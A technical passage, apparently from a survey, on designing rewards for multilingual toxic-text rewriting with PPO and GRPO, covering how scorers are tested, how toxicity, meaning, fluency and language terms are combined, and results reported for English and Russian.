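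The scorer should also be tested on how well it ranks rewrites of the same sentence, which neither F1 nor AUC measures. AUC compares unrelated texts, such as a string of slurs and a remark about the weather, but during training the scorer has to compare rewrites that are often very similar. For "Your plan is idiotic", the generator might write "Your plan is stupid", "Your plan is bad, as usual", "Your plan is bad" and "I don't think your plan will work". Native speakers decide which rewrite in each pair is more offensive, and the test counts how often the scorer gives the same order. Four rewrites make six pairs, so a scorer that orders five correctly has a ranking accuracy of 83% on that sentence, compared with 50% for guessing. The count should exclude pairs that the annotators can't agree on. A scorer with an AUC of 0.92 could still do poorly on this test, and then the reward would be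 mostly noise once the generator had stopped using obvious slurs.

The last test covers mixed and transliterated text. A Hindi test set, for example, should have each sentence in Devanagari, in Latin letters and in Hinglish, with several common spellings. Scores should be similar across the versions. If they drop sharply in one version, the generator could lower its measured toxicity just by switching to it. Dan and colleagues attribute some of this weakness to the way models split words into pieces, which fails on unusual spellings. They suggest models that read individual characters or bytes as an alternative. Kumar and colleagues found that adding real multilingual conversations to their translated training data made PolyGuard more robust on code-switched text.

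## Combining toxicity, meaning, fluency and language in one reward

A scorer that passes all of these tests still measures only toxicity, which isn't enough for rewriting because a model can remove the toxicity and lose the meaning. LLaMa did this with Spanish insults and again in Russian, where Dementieva and colleagues measured a non-toxicity of 0.896 but a similarity of only 0.285. DetoxLLM, a specialised English rewriting model trained on pairs generated by ChatGPT, had the same problem. In a comparison by Yu and colleagues, it matched the human rewrites on non-toxicity (95.4% against 95.5%) but scored lower on similarity (0.59 against 0.77).

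The reward therefore needs a term for meaning, and usually terms for fluency and language too. The rule that combines them determines whether a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another.

### Sums, products and thresholds

Suppose the toxic sentence is "Only an idiot would close the library on Sundays", and the generator writes four rewrites:

- Faithful: "It makes no sense to close the library on Sundays."
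- Near copy: "Only an idiot would shut the library on Sundays."
- Off-topic: "I hope you have a lovely weekend."
- Word deletion: "Only an would close the library on Sundays."

The simplest way to combine the terms is a weighted sum, like the reward of Yu and colleagues:

$$R(x,y)=\lambda\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}(y)+\mathrm{Sim}(x,y)$$

The table applies this sum and two other rules to invented non-toxicity and similarity scores for the four rewrites.

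| Rewrite | NonToxic | Sim | Sum, λ = 1 | Sum, λ = 3 | Product | Sim at least 0.72? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 3.55 | 0.765 | Yes |
| Near copy | 0.20 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.57 | 0.194 | Yes |
| Off-topic | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.19 | 3.17 | 0.198 | No |
| Word deletion | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.65 | 3.15 | 0.675 | Yes |

With λ = 1, the faithful rewrite scores highest and word deletion second. With λ = 3, the off-topic sentence overtakes word deletion, and once λ exceeds about 7.2, it also scores higher than the faithful rewrite. This happens because a weighted sum trades the two terms at a fixed rate. At λ = 3, an extra 0.1 of non-toxicity makes up for a loss of 0.3 in similarity, even when hardly any similarity is left.

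Yu and colleagues tried λ values of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on English and chose 5. Raising λ from 1 to 5 increased the share of non-toxic outputs from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered similarity from 0.845 to 0.824. At 7, the non-toxic share fell to 95.2%. They suggest that the classifier in the reward missed some insults that the evaluation classifier caught, so giving it more weight couldn't help. Average similarity stayed above 0.82 even at 7, so the generator stayed on topic. This is likely partly because it started from a model that could already rewrite and seldom produced off-topic text for training to reinforce. A generator with a weaker start, for example in a language with few training pairs, would probably produce more off-topic text.

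A term's influence also depends on how much it varies. If every rewrite of a sentence has a similarity between 0.82 and 0.86 while non-toxicity ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, non-toxicity determines the ranking at almost any sensible λ. A λ that works with an English classifier may therefore work differently with a Hindi one, because the two classifiers' scores may vary by different amounts. MO-GRPO, a variant of GRPO, automatically rescales the terms to correct for differences in variation.

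Multiplying the two scores removes most of the off-topic problem. The off-topic sentence scores 0.198, while word deletion scores 0.675. Making the off-topic sentence even less toxic can't raise its product above its similarity of 0.20. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) used an older, related method, the harmonic mean, to combine a style score with a content score. The unweighted harmonic mean gives the faithful rewrite 0.87, word deletion 0.82, and the other two 0.33 each.

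Multiplying the toxicity score by the similarity score only works if both are positive. Najafi and colleagues trained on raw classifier scores, which can be negative, such as −2.8 for a toxic text. Multiplying that score by a similarity of 0.9 gives −2.52, while a similarity of 0.2 gives a higher reward of −0.56. Training on this product would therefore teach the generator to change the meaning whenever it failed to remove the toxicity.

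The PAN competition ranks systems by a product, the joint score J. The 2025 version of J, as Dang and D'Elia give it, needs a human rewrite to calculate fluency and 60% of the similarity score. Using it as the reward would therefore limit training to toxic sentences that already have human rewrites, which gives up the main advantage of reinforcement learning.

The third option is a hard threshold. Wang (2026), in *AMEND*, describes an "evasion trap" in weighted sums: a rewrite can change the subject entirely and still get an acceptable total. AMEND is a system that generates several English rewrites and picks one. It first discards any candidate with a similarity below 0.72 or a fluency below 0.70, then ranks the rest by

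$$U=0.55\,(1-T)+0.30\,S+0.15\,F$$

where T is toxicity, S similarity and F fluency. If no candidate passes, AMEND accepts none of them.

Of the four library rewrites, the off-topic one fails on similarity, and word deletion would probably fail on fluency. The near copy passes but ranks below the faithful rewrite, scoring 0.536 against 0.885 if both have a fluency of 0.9. This first selection has no toxicity threshold, so a near copy could be chosen if nothing better passed, although AMEND then tries once to repair any remaining toxic words. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), an entry in the 2025 PAN competition, instead set its threshold on toxicity and retried any rewrite with a toxicity probability above 0.5.

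AMEND chooses among finished candidates without training a model, so it can't show what a generator would learn from such a rule. Its results also don't establish whether the thresholds help. On 100 English ParaDetox sentences, choosing among rewrites from three prompts gave a joint score of 0.589, compared with 0.539 for the best single prompt. But Wang does not test a plain weighted sum on the same candidates, so the gain may simply come from having more rewrites to choose from. The joint score is also crude, because it relies on a list of toxic words and on word overlap with a human rewrite.

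In training, a hard threshold also gives every output below it the same reward, so if all the rewrites of a sentence fail, a near miss scores the same as nonsense. *LANG* (2026), a method for multilingual reasoning, uses an all-or-nothing reward like this, which is 1 if the output's language, format and answer are all correct and 0 otherwise.

A reward with several levels loses less information. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematical problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. They gave 0 to an output with a broken format or repetition, 0.1 to a well-formed wrong answer, 1 to a correct answer, and 1.1 to a correct answer with enough of its reasoning in the target language, so a model could never gain reward by giving up a correct answer to improve its language. They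 required 10% of the reasoning steps to be in the target language at first, and raised this towards 95% as the model improved. When they made the bonus proportional to the share of target-language steps, the models switched to the target language faster, but their accuracy was lower throughout. A similarity threshold for rewriting toxic text could rise in the same way, starting low enough that some outputs always pass.

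The 0.72 figure doesn't carry over to other scorers. AMEND prompts a language model to rate similarity, whereas most training rewards compare embeddings. On the embedding measure in MultiParaDetox, the Russian human rewrites averaged 0.720, so a threshold of 0.72 would reject a large share of them. It would reject far fewer of the Ukrainian rewrites, which averaged 0.897. It makes more sense to set the threshold separately for each language, for example at the level that 90% of human rewrites reach.

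### Measuring meaning

Yu and colleagues measure similarity with Sentence-BERT, a family of models trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. LaBSE, the usual multilingual choice, covers 109 languages. *Very Low Resource Sentence Alignment* (2022) describes it as a pair of encoders with shared parameters, one for a source sentence and one for its translation. The encoders are trained to rank the true translation above other sentences.

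That training makes LaBSE good at recognising equivalent sentences but worse at measuring how much meaning two sentences share. *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports a correlation of 0.728 with human similarity ratings in English, against 0.792 for Sentence-BERT. A rewriting reward depends on measuring shared meaning, because it has to compare rewrites that each keep part of the original meaning.

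Sentence-BERT's weakness is language coverage. *Few-shot Controllable Style Transfer for Low-Resource Multilingual Settings* (2021) compared multilingual Sentence-BERT and LaBSE with human similarity ratings in Indian languages. Sentence-BERT was trained on parallel text for only three of the Indian languages in the study (Hindi, Gujarati and Marathi), and its rank correlations with the ratings were between 0.18 and 0.36. LaBSE agreed with the ratings more closely, especially in Bengali and Kannada. Choosing between the two on an English benchmark would therefore have led to the wrong model for these languages.

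In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their own similarity model for Tibetan. They took an encoder with extra Tibetan training, fine-tuned it on Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs, and tested it on pairs with different degrees of shared meaning before using it as a reward. Researchers working in other languages could run a similar test with *SemRel2024* (2024), a collection of semantic relatedness datasets in 13 languages. Its simplest baseline measures how many words two sentences share. If an embedding model can't beat that baseline in some language, there is little reason to use it in the reward.

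Even an accurate similarity score causes problems if the reward keeps rising until similarity reaches 1. An unchanged copy has a similarity of 1 by definition, as Moskovskiy and colleagues note, and a good rewrite has to score lower because it leaves out the insult. In the nine-language dataset, Dementieva and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.820 for the English human rewrites, 0.811 for the Spanish and 0.909 for the German. Rewarding similarity above those levels mostly means rewarding the generator for leaving toxic words in.

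Their results also show that the incentive to copy varies between languages. The last column gives the sum of the two scores, which equals the average reward under Yu and colleagues' formula with λ = 1.

| Language and method | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, human rewrites | 0.864 | 0.820 | 1.684 |
| English, deletion of listed words | 0.662 | 0.956 | 1.618 |
| English, unchanged copy | 0.090 | 0.999 | 1.089 |
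| German, human rewrites | 0.809 | 0.909 | 1.718 |
| German, deletion of listed words | 0.454 | 0.989 | 1.443 |
| German, unchanged copy | 0.352 | 0.999 | 1.351 |

In English, deleting listed words scores almost as high as a human rewrite. In German, leaving the text unchanged scores nearly as high as deletion, because the classifier rates the toxic originals as fairly non-toxic.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, encountered the copying problem when training a model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems would translate them badly. In early versions, the similarity reward kept increasing as similarity approached 1, which encouraged the model to make only minimal edits, and training collapsed earlier. They replaced it with a step reward of +0.5 if similarity is at least 0.70 and −0.5 if it is lower.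 This is an observation from development, as they give no figures for the two versions.

Their reasoning applies only partly to detoxification, where a minimal edit is often ideal. In Wang's experiments, AMEND chose the rewrite from its minimal-editing prompt 57% of the time. The problem is a copy that keeps the insult. Capping the similarity score at the level of a typical human rewrite would address this, because similarity above the cap would not increase the reward. With a cap of 0.85, the near copy no longer scores higher on similarity than the faithful rewrite, and the reward still doesn't penalise a good one-word edit.

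A similarity threshold in the reward discourages lost meaning but doesn't prevent it, because other terms can outweigh the penalty. In Zogaj and colleagues' reward, similarity has a weight of 0.8, so the reward falls by 0.8 points when similarity drops below 0.70. The main term adds 5 times the drop in estimated translation quality, up to a limit, so a drop of 0.16 offsets this penalty. The trained model lowered average estimated quality by about that much, from 0.63 to 0.48.

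Zhang and colleagues shape the similarity score s differently. Below a threshold τ it counts as 0, and above it they stretch the remaining range:

$$R_{\mathrm{sim}}=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}$$

If τ is 0.56, an increase in similarity from 0.85 to 0.97 raises the reward by 0.27 instead of 0.12. This suits the tasks the formula was used for, translation and headline writing, where each output is compared with a reference answer and the goal is a perfect match. Detoxification compares the output with the toxic source, so the same formula would more than double the extra reward for copying.

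Comparing the output with both the source and a human rewrite, as PAN did in 2025, discourages copying the source. Suppose the human rewrite has a similarity of 0.82 to the source. With weights of 0.4 for similarity to the source and 0.6 for similarity to the human rewrite, an unchanged copy scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.892, while an output identical to the human rewrite scores 0.4 × 0.82 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.928. If outputs were compared only with the source, the copy would score 1 and the human rewrite 0.82.

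The 2019 style-transfer framework trained a second model to reverse the rewriting, and measured content by how well that model could reconstruct the original sentence from the output, rather than by comparing embeddings. This reward is a poor fit for detoxification, because the second model can recover the exact insult only if the output still contains some trace of it.

### Fluency

Yu and colleagues leave fluency out of the reward and rely on the KL penalty and other limits on drift to preserve it. This seems to have been enough in English, since their best model wrote grammatical sentences about as often as the human rewriters. The Ukrainian results in MultiParaDetox show why it might not be enough in other languages.

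| Ukrainian | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.872 | 0.897 | 0.669 | 0.523 |
| Deletion of listed words | 0.872 | 0.944 | 0.163 | 0.134 |

Deleting toxic words scores as high as the human rewrites on non-toxicity and higher on similarity. A reward of λ · NonToxic + Sim would therefore favour deletion on average, whatever the value of λ. Only the fluency score penalises the broken sentences that deletion leaves.

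For English, a grammar classifier like the one ParaDetox uses for FL can also supply the fluency term. Zogaj and colleagues combine such a classifier with LanguageTool, which counts grammar errors. They also penalise rewrites that are less than half or more than twice as long as the source, because padding can raise other scores without improving the text.

Many languages have no such classifier. The predictability score from MultiParaDetox can be used instead, but predictable text is often bland, so a reward that keeps rising with predictability would push the generator towards stock phrases. Requiring only a minimum score avoids this, since a rewrite that is already grammatical doesn't need to become more so. The minimum again has to suit the language and the measure. AMEND's 0.70 would be too strict for this score in Ukrainian, where the human rewrites average only 0.669.

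### Keeping the output in the right language

A multilingual similarity score can miss an answer in the wrong language, so the reward also needs a language check. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check from a reward that also included embedding similarity and BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference, similarity on Tibetan–Chinese translation fell from 0.6175 to 0.2312. It was 0.5593 before reinforcement learning, so training without the check made the model much worse, and its outputs often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. They did not run the same test on their final reward, which has no BLEU term.

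The language check gives 1 if the output uses a single language and 0 if it mixes languages. Zhang and colleagues call this a hard constraint, but the final reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.5 for the rescaled similarity and 1.0 for language. A mixed output with perfect similarity therefore gets 1.5, more than the 1.45 for a single-language output with a rescaled similarity of 0.3. Multiplying by the language score instead of adding it would make the constraint hard.

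Their check tests only which script the characters belong to. That works well for a language with its own script, such as Tibetan or Amharic, although a strict version would also reject a sentence containing a brand name in Latin letters. It can't distinguish languages that share a script, such as Spanish and Italian. Those need a language identifier, a classifier that guesses which language a text is in. FastText, which many identifiers use, sums the embeddings of a text's words and short character sequences, as *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains. A short insult contains few of these, so one name or borrowed word can change the result.

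Identifiers also have trouble with the kind of text used in detoxification. According to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025), the standard fastText identifier was trained mainly on Wikipedia, which looks very different from abusive comments. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) presents an identifier for 1,665 languages and lists closely related languages and noisy data among the main difficulties. Hinglish is especially difficult because an identifier with no label for it must label it Hindi, English or something else, and may label the toxic sentence and its rewrite differently.

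A partial remedy is to check whether the language identifier gives the output the same label as the input, whatever that label is. If it mistakes a Ukrainian insult for Russian, it will often make the same mistake about the rewrite, so the labels will still match. *Magistral* (2025), a report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, describes a check of this kind. In early experiments without one, outputs mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated a tenth of their English problems into six other languages and added a bonus of 0.1 whenever fastText assigned the problem, the reasoning and the answer to the same language. They report that this was enough to keep mixing to a minimum.

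However, a text that mixes languages can easily pass a check that gives the whole text a single language label. Wang and colleagues reproduced M-Thinker, a reasoning method that combines such a check with a stronger judge model's score for how well the reasoning aligns across languages. Its reasoning often contained English and Chinese words but had enough of the target language to pass. On one mathematical benchmark, 38.2% of its outputs were correct and had at least 80% of their steps in the target language. Raising the threshold to 95% cut this share to 22.9%. With the researchers' own method, which checks each line separately, the share fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

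The same whole-text check worked fairly well without the judge's score, which suggests that mixing languages was worthwhile only when another part of the reward favoured it. In detoxification, a multilingual similarity score could favour mixing too.

Checking smaller pieces is harder for short comments, because the language identifier has even less text to work with in each piece. If the identifier makes many mistakes, a small bonus is safer than a gate. For example, if it wrongly rejects 10% of good rewrites, each of those loses 0.1 with a bonus of 0.1, but loses its whole reward with a gate. The errors probably aren't random, so a gate could also train the generator to avoid ordinary words that resemble another language.

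One reward that follows from these results is

$$R=L\cdot\mathrm{NonToxic}\cdot\min\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{Sim}}{c},\,1\right)$$

for outputs that reach a minimum fluency, and 0 for the rest. Here c is the similarity of a typical human rewrite in that language. L is 1 if the output is in the right language and lower if it is not, down to 0 where the identifier is reliable. With c = 0.85 and L = 1, the faithful rewrite scores 0.90, the near copy 0.20 and the off-topic sentence 0.23. Word deletion would score 0.75 if it passed the fluency minimum, which it should not. This formula would still need testing in training, language by language.

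### Rewarding each sentence or passage

The rewards described so far score the output once, when it is complete. This is reasonable for a one-sentence rewrite, but in a longer continuation a single score doesn't show which sentence was toxic, so training adjusts the harmless sentences along with the abusive one.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, addressed this by scoring the text with Perspective API after every sentence and rewarding the change. If P_j is the toxicity score of the first j sentences together, the reward for sentence j is

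$$r_j=P_{j-1}-P_j$$

Adding these rewards over all n sentences cancels every intermediate score:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j=P_0-P_n=(1-P_n)-(1-P_0)$$

The term 1 − P_n is the usual reward for the whole text. P_0 is the score before the generator has written anything, so it is the same for every output to a given prompt. The total therefore differs from the whole-text reward only by a constant, and the outputs keep the same ranking. This holds exactly only if training weights early and late rewards equally. Credit assignment does change, meaning that training makes different parts of the output more or less likely.

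Suppose P_0 is 0.05 and the scores after three sentences are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.45. The rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and +0.15, which add up to −0.40. The whole-text reward would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is 0.95 higher, and this difference would be the same for any other continuation. Most of the penalty falls on the second sentence, which contains the insult. The third sentence earns 0.15 just for diluting the insult, but the whole-text reward creates the same incentive.

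Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with PPO on English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and compared the two rewards. They measured expected maximum toxicity with four continuations per prompt.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| Whole-text reward | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| Sentence-level reward | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity also fell much faster during training with the sentence-level reward, and perplexity stayed close to the original model's. The best possible generator is the same under both rewards, so the sentence-level reward helps by making learning more efficient within a limited number of steps. It helped even though the continuations were only a few sentences long, with at most 48 tokens (words or word pieces).

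The method requires a scorer call for every sentence. It also needs a reliable way to find sentence boundaries, which is harder in a language like Thai that doesn't normally mark them with full stops. In single-sentence rewriting there is only one reward, so the method makes no difference.

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, went further and rewarded individual tokens. A language model marked the passages responsible for each output's toxicity score, and the tokens in those passages received an additional reward. For detoxification, this reward had a weight of 0.5 and the Perspective score a weight of 1. In English experiments, training needed fewer samples than PPO with the Perspective reward alone, both when GPT-3.5 critiqued GPT-2 large and when Llama 2 critiqued its own outputs. But these extra rewards don't cancel out as the sentence-level ones do, so they can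 change which outputs score best.

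## Training with policy gradients: PPO and GRPO

Training on a human rewrite makes the words in that rewrite more likely, but a reward only scores text the generator has already written. Policy-gradient methods therefore sample outputs from the generator and make those with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

The simplest of these methods is REINFORCE. The generator writes an output y for an input x, the scorer computes the reward, and the training program moves the generator's weights θ in the direction

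$$R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The gradient ∇ log π points towards weights that make the output y more likely, and the reward sets the size of the step. Averaged over many outputs, these steps point in the direction that increases the expected reward fastest.

Single steps are very noisy, though. The four library rewrites from the previous section all had positive rewards at λ = 1, from 1.17 for the near copy to 1.75 for the faithful rewrite, so REINFORCE would make any of them more likely whenever the generator wrote it. In the long run, the faithful rewrite would gain the most and the others would become less likely, because probabilities add up to 1, but many single steps would make a worse rewrite more likely.

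Subtracting a baseline b from the reward removes much of this noise:

$$\big(R(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The difference R − b is the simplest form of the advantage. As long as b doesn't depend on the sampled output, it leaves the average direction unchanged, because

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

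A toy case with two outputs shows how much a baseline can help. The generator picks the faithful rewrite (reward 1.75) or the near copy (reward 1.17) with equal probability, and one weight controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for the faithful rewrite and −0.5 for the near copy. Without a baseline, the two possible steps are 1.75 × 0.5 = +0.875 and 1.17 × (−0.5) = −0.585. Their average, +0.145, is the correct step, but each differs from it by 0.73. With the average reward of 1.46 as the baseline, the steps are 0.29 × 0.5 and (−0.29) × (−0.5), which both equal +0.145. A real generator has billions of weights and far more than two outputs, so a baseline removes only part of the noise.

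Policy-gradient methods differ mostly in how they compute the baseline. Reinforce-Detoxify, the early GPT-2 experiment, used the score of the model's most probable continuation. PPO trains a second model to predict the reward, and GRPO averages the rewards of several outputs for the same input.

### PPO step by step

One round of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) goes as follows.

1. The generator writes an output for each input in a batch. The training program stores the probability of every token under the generator as it was at that moment, π_old.
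2. The scorer computes the reward for each finished output.
3. The program charges every token −β log(π_θ/π_ref) for drifting from the reference model, and adds the reward at the last token.
4. A value model estimates, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Comparing these estimates with what followed gives each token an advantage.
5. The program updates the generator, usually several times on the same batch, and trains the value model to predict better.

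The value model lets PPO give different advantages to different words in one output. Suppose it predicts a total reward of 1.50 before the first word of a library rewrite, and 1.20 once the generator has written "Only an idiot". Those words then have an advantage of about −0.30, ignoring the KL penalty. If the prediction stays at 1.20 to the end and the reward is 1.20, the remaining words have an advantage of zero. This works only when the value model is accurate, which is hard to achieve when the reward arrives at the last token.

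Sampling text is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. But after a few updates the generator is no longer the model that wrote the batch, and its old outputs become a poor guide. PPO therefore limits how far each token's probability can profitably move. Najafi and colleagues give the standard formula, which the program maximises for each token t:

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

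A common value for ε is 0.2. The objective then stops increasing once a token with a positive advantage rises from a probability of 0.10 to 0.12, or a token with a negative advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the minimum is the unclipped value, so the next update can still lower the token's probability.

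Clipping only limits how much a token's probability can change in a single round. If the probability rose by the maximum 20% every round, it could go from 0.10 to 0.12, then to 0.144, and reach 0.62 after ten rounds. The KL penalty restrains the total drift across rounds.

### GRPO step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no value model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, it comes from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which introduced it in work on mathematics. A round has these steps:

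1. The generator writes G outputs to each input.
2. The scorer computes the rewards R₁ to R_G.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in an output receives that output's advantage, and the program applies PPO's clipped formula.
5. The KL penalty enters the objective directly, instead of entering the reward.

For output i, the advantage is

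$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

and the program maximises the average, over all outputs and over the tokens in each, of

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

The expression in large brackets estimates the KL divergence using one token at a time. It is zero when the two models assign a token the same probability and positive otherwise, whereas the plain log-ratio can be negative. If the reference model assigns a token a probability of 0.005 and the generator assigns it 0.02, the ratio is 0.25 and the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.25 + 1.39 − 1 = 0.64.

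Yu and colleagues write both parts differently. Their clipped term uses π_θ/π_ref instead of the standard π_θ/π_old. Taken literally, this would remove the incentive to move any token more than ε away from the reference model over the whole run, rather than within one round. Their KL term also uses π_θ/π_ref, the inverse of the standard ratio. For the same token, the term would be 4 − 1.39 − 1 = 1.61, and its average would no longer equal the KL divergence. They trained with Hugging Face's TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning) library and mostly default settings, so these are probably mistakes in the write-up. Anyone implementing GRPO from a paper should use the standard form, which *Mending the Holes* (2026), a study of multilingual translation, also uses.

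### Advantages for the four library rewrites

If the four library rewrites form one GRPO group, their rewards at λ = 1 average 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.26. The faithful rewrite's advantage is (1.75 − 1.44)/0.26, or about +1.18. The table also gives the advantages for λ = 3 and for the product of the two scores.

| Rewrite | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage | Reward, λ = 3 | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
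|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 1.75 | +1.18 | 3.55 | +0.91 | 0.765 | +1.16 |
| Near copy | 1.17 | −1.03 | 1.57 | −1.69 | 0.194 | −1.00 |
| Off-topic | 1.19 | −0.95 | 3.17 | +0.41 | 0.198 | −0.99 |
| Word deletion | 1.65 | +0.80 | 3.15 | +0.38 | 0.675 | +0.82 |

At λ = 3 the faithful rewrite still has the highest reward, but training would also make "I hope you have a lovely weekend" more likely. The near copy's very low reward pulls the average down to 2.86, so this off-topic sentence scores above average. The off-topic sentence's advantage turns positive at a λ of about 1.9, well below the 7.2 at which its reward would exceed the faithful rewrite's. When checking a reward, it therefore matters which outputs score above average as well as which one scores highest.

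The group's average reward rises as the generator improves. At λ = 1, word deletion has an advantage of +0.80, so GRPO would make every word of the resulting broken sentence more likely. In a later group with three faithful rewrites and one deletion, the average would be 1.725 and the deletion's advantage would be −1.73. GRPO can therefore make an off-topic or ungrammatical output more likely early in training and less likely later, provided the generator still writes enough better outputs for comparison.

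These numbers depend on the group as well as the reward. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a replacement for PPO's clipping, points out that GRPO's advantages vary with group size, the diversity of the rewards, and the formula for the standard deviation. The table divides the sum of the squared deviations by four. Some programs divide by three, which would shrink the advantages by 13% and make the KL penalty relatively stronger.

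GRPO's normalization helps in multilingual training when classifiers for different languages score on different scales. If a Hindi classifier scores every rewrite of a sentence 0.3 lower than an English one would, subtracting the group's average removes the difference. If its scores vary half as much, dividing by the standard deviation corrects for that, at least when the toxicity score is the whole reward. Because of this division, doubling every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so it doesn't weaken the effect of β as it would in PPO with unscaled rewards.

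But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. If four good rewrites have rewards of 1.74, 1.75, 1.75 and 1.76, the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the first has an advantage of −1.41 and the last +1.41. These are larger than the gap between the faithful rewrite and the average in the table, yet a reward difference of 0.01 may well be classifier error. In a language where the scorer ranks similar rewrites badly, GRPO would train on such errors as strongly as on real differences in quality. Some variants leave out the division for this reason, and a training program could also skip groups whose rewards barely differ.

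### An early PPO run in English and Russian

Najafi and colleagues applied PPO to rewriting in ToxiCleanse RL, their entry in the 2024 PAN competition. They fine-tuned ten open models on the competition's training pairs (19,700 in English and 11,100 in Russian) and chose a descendant of Mistral 7B. They then trained that model further with PPO, using the fine-tuned version as the reference.

The paper's reward formula contains only the XLM-RoBERTa classifier's non-toxic logit and a KL term, so only the KL term discouraged the generator from changing the meaning. The introduction describes a reward based on both similarity and toxicity, but the conclusion lists a similarity reward as future work.

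The table gives their results on the development sentences, of which PAN supplied 400 per language.

| Model | STA | SIM | ChrF | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, supervised | 0.796 | 0.875 | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| English, then PPO | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.760 | 0.541 |
| Russian, supervised | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.470 |
| Russian, then PPO | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.499 |

J rose in both languages, but in Russian STA stayed at 0.80, so the whole gain came from similarity to the source and overlap with human rewrites, which the reward didn't measure. In English, STA rose by 0.012, or about five sentences in 400. PAN calculates STA with an XLM-RoBERTa classifier too, so a real drop in toxicity should have been easy to see. Perhaps the logit rose mainly on outputs that were already non-toxic, where a higher logit hardly changes STA. Reward scores from before and after training would settle this,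 but Najafi and colleagues don't report them.

They also report no repeated runs, so ordinary variation between runs could explain gains of 0.02 to 0.03. Supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference, raising J for the original Mistral 7B from 0.37 to 0.491 in English and from 0.32 to 0.44 in Russian. Their tables also need some caution, because Llama 3 without fine-tuning has the same four scores in English and Russian, which looks like a copying error.

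The value model's setup is unclear. Najafi and colleagues write that they initialised it from the reward model and that both were the same size as the generator, but an XLM-RoBERTa toxicity classifier is normally far smaller than a 7-billion-parameter generator.

On the 600 test sentences per language, the PPO models had a J of 0.504 in English and 0.508 in Russian. Human raters ranked them second in English and seventh in Russian. These results show that PPO can train a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model in two languages without obviously damaging it, but they are weak evidence that a toxicity reward reduced toxicity.

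### GRPO for English rewriting

The most detailed experiment with GRPO, by Yu and colleagues (EMNLP 2025), covers only English. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B in two stages, using a method they called GEM.

The supervised stage sampled 20% of the ParaDetox training pairs (2,186) and kept the 2,011 with a similarity of at least 0.5. The GRPO stage used about 11,000 toxic sentences, with λ = 5 in the reward. The generator wrote four outputs per sentence in each of five passes through the data, so the scorers rated roughly 220,000 outputs.

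They evaluated the models with a different toxicity classifier and a different similarity model from those in the reward. This is a strength, because a generator that had only learned the quirks of its reward would probably do worse under other scorers. The results on the 671 ParaDetox test sentences follow, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | STA | SIM | FL | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.53 | 77.33 | 88.23 | 65.36 |
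| ParaDetox's BART model | 90.31 | 85.77 | 88.97 | 67.83 |
| YOPO (prompt-tuned T5) | 82.27 | 89.40 | 87.03 | 62.56 |
| DetoxLLM | 95.38 | 59.15 | 97.62 | 54.70 |
| Llama, five examples in the prompt | 66.32 | 58.58 | 96.72 | 37.49 |
| Llama, supervised on all pairs | 86.14 | 83.12 | 93.14 | 65.36 |
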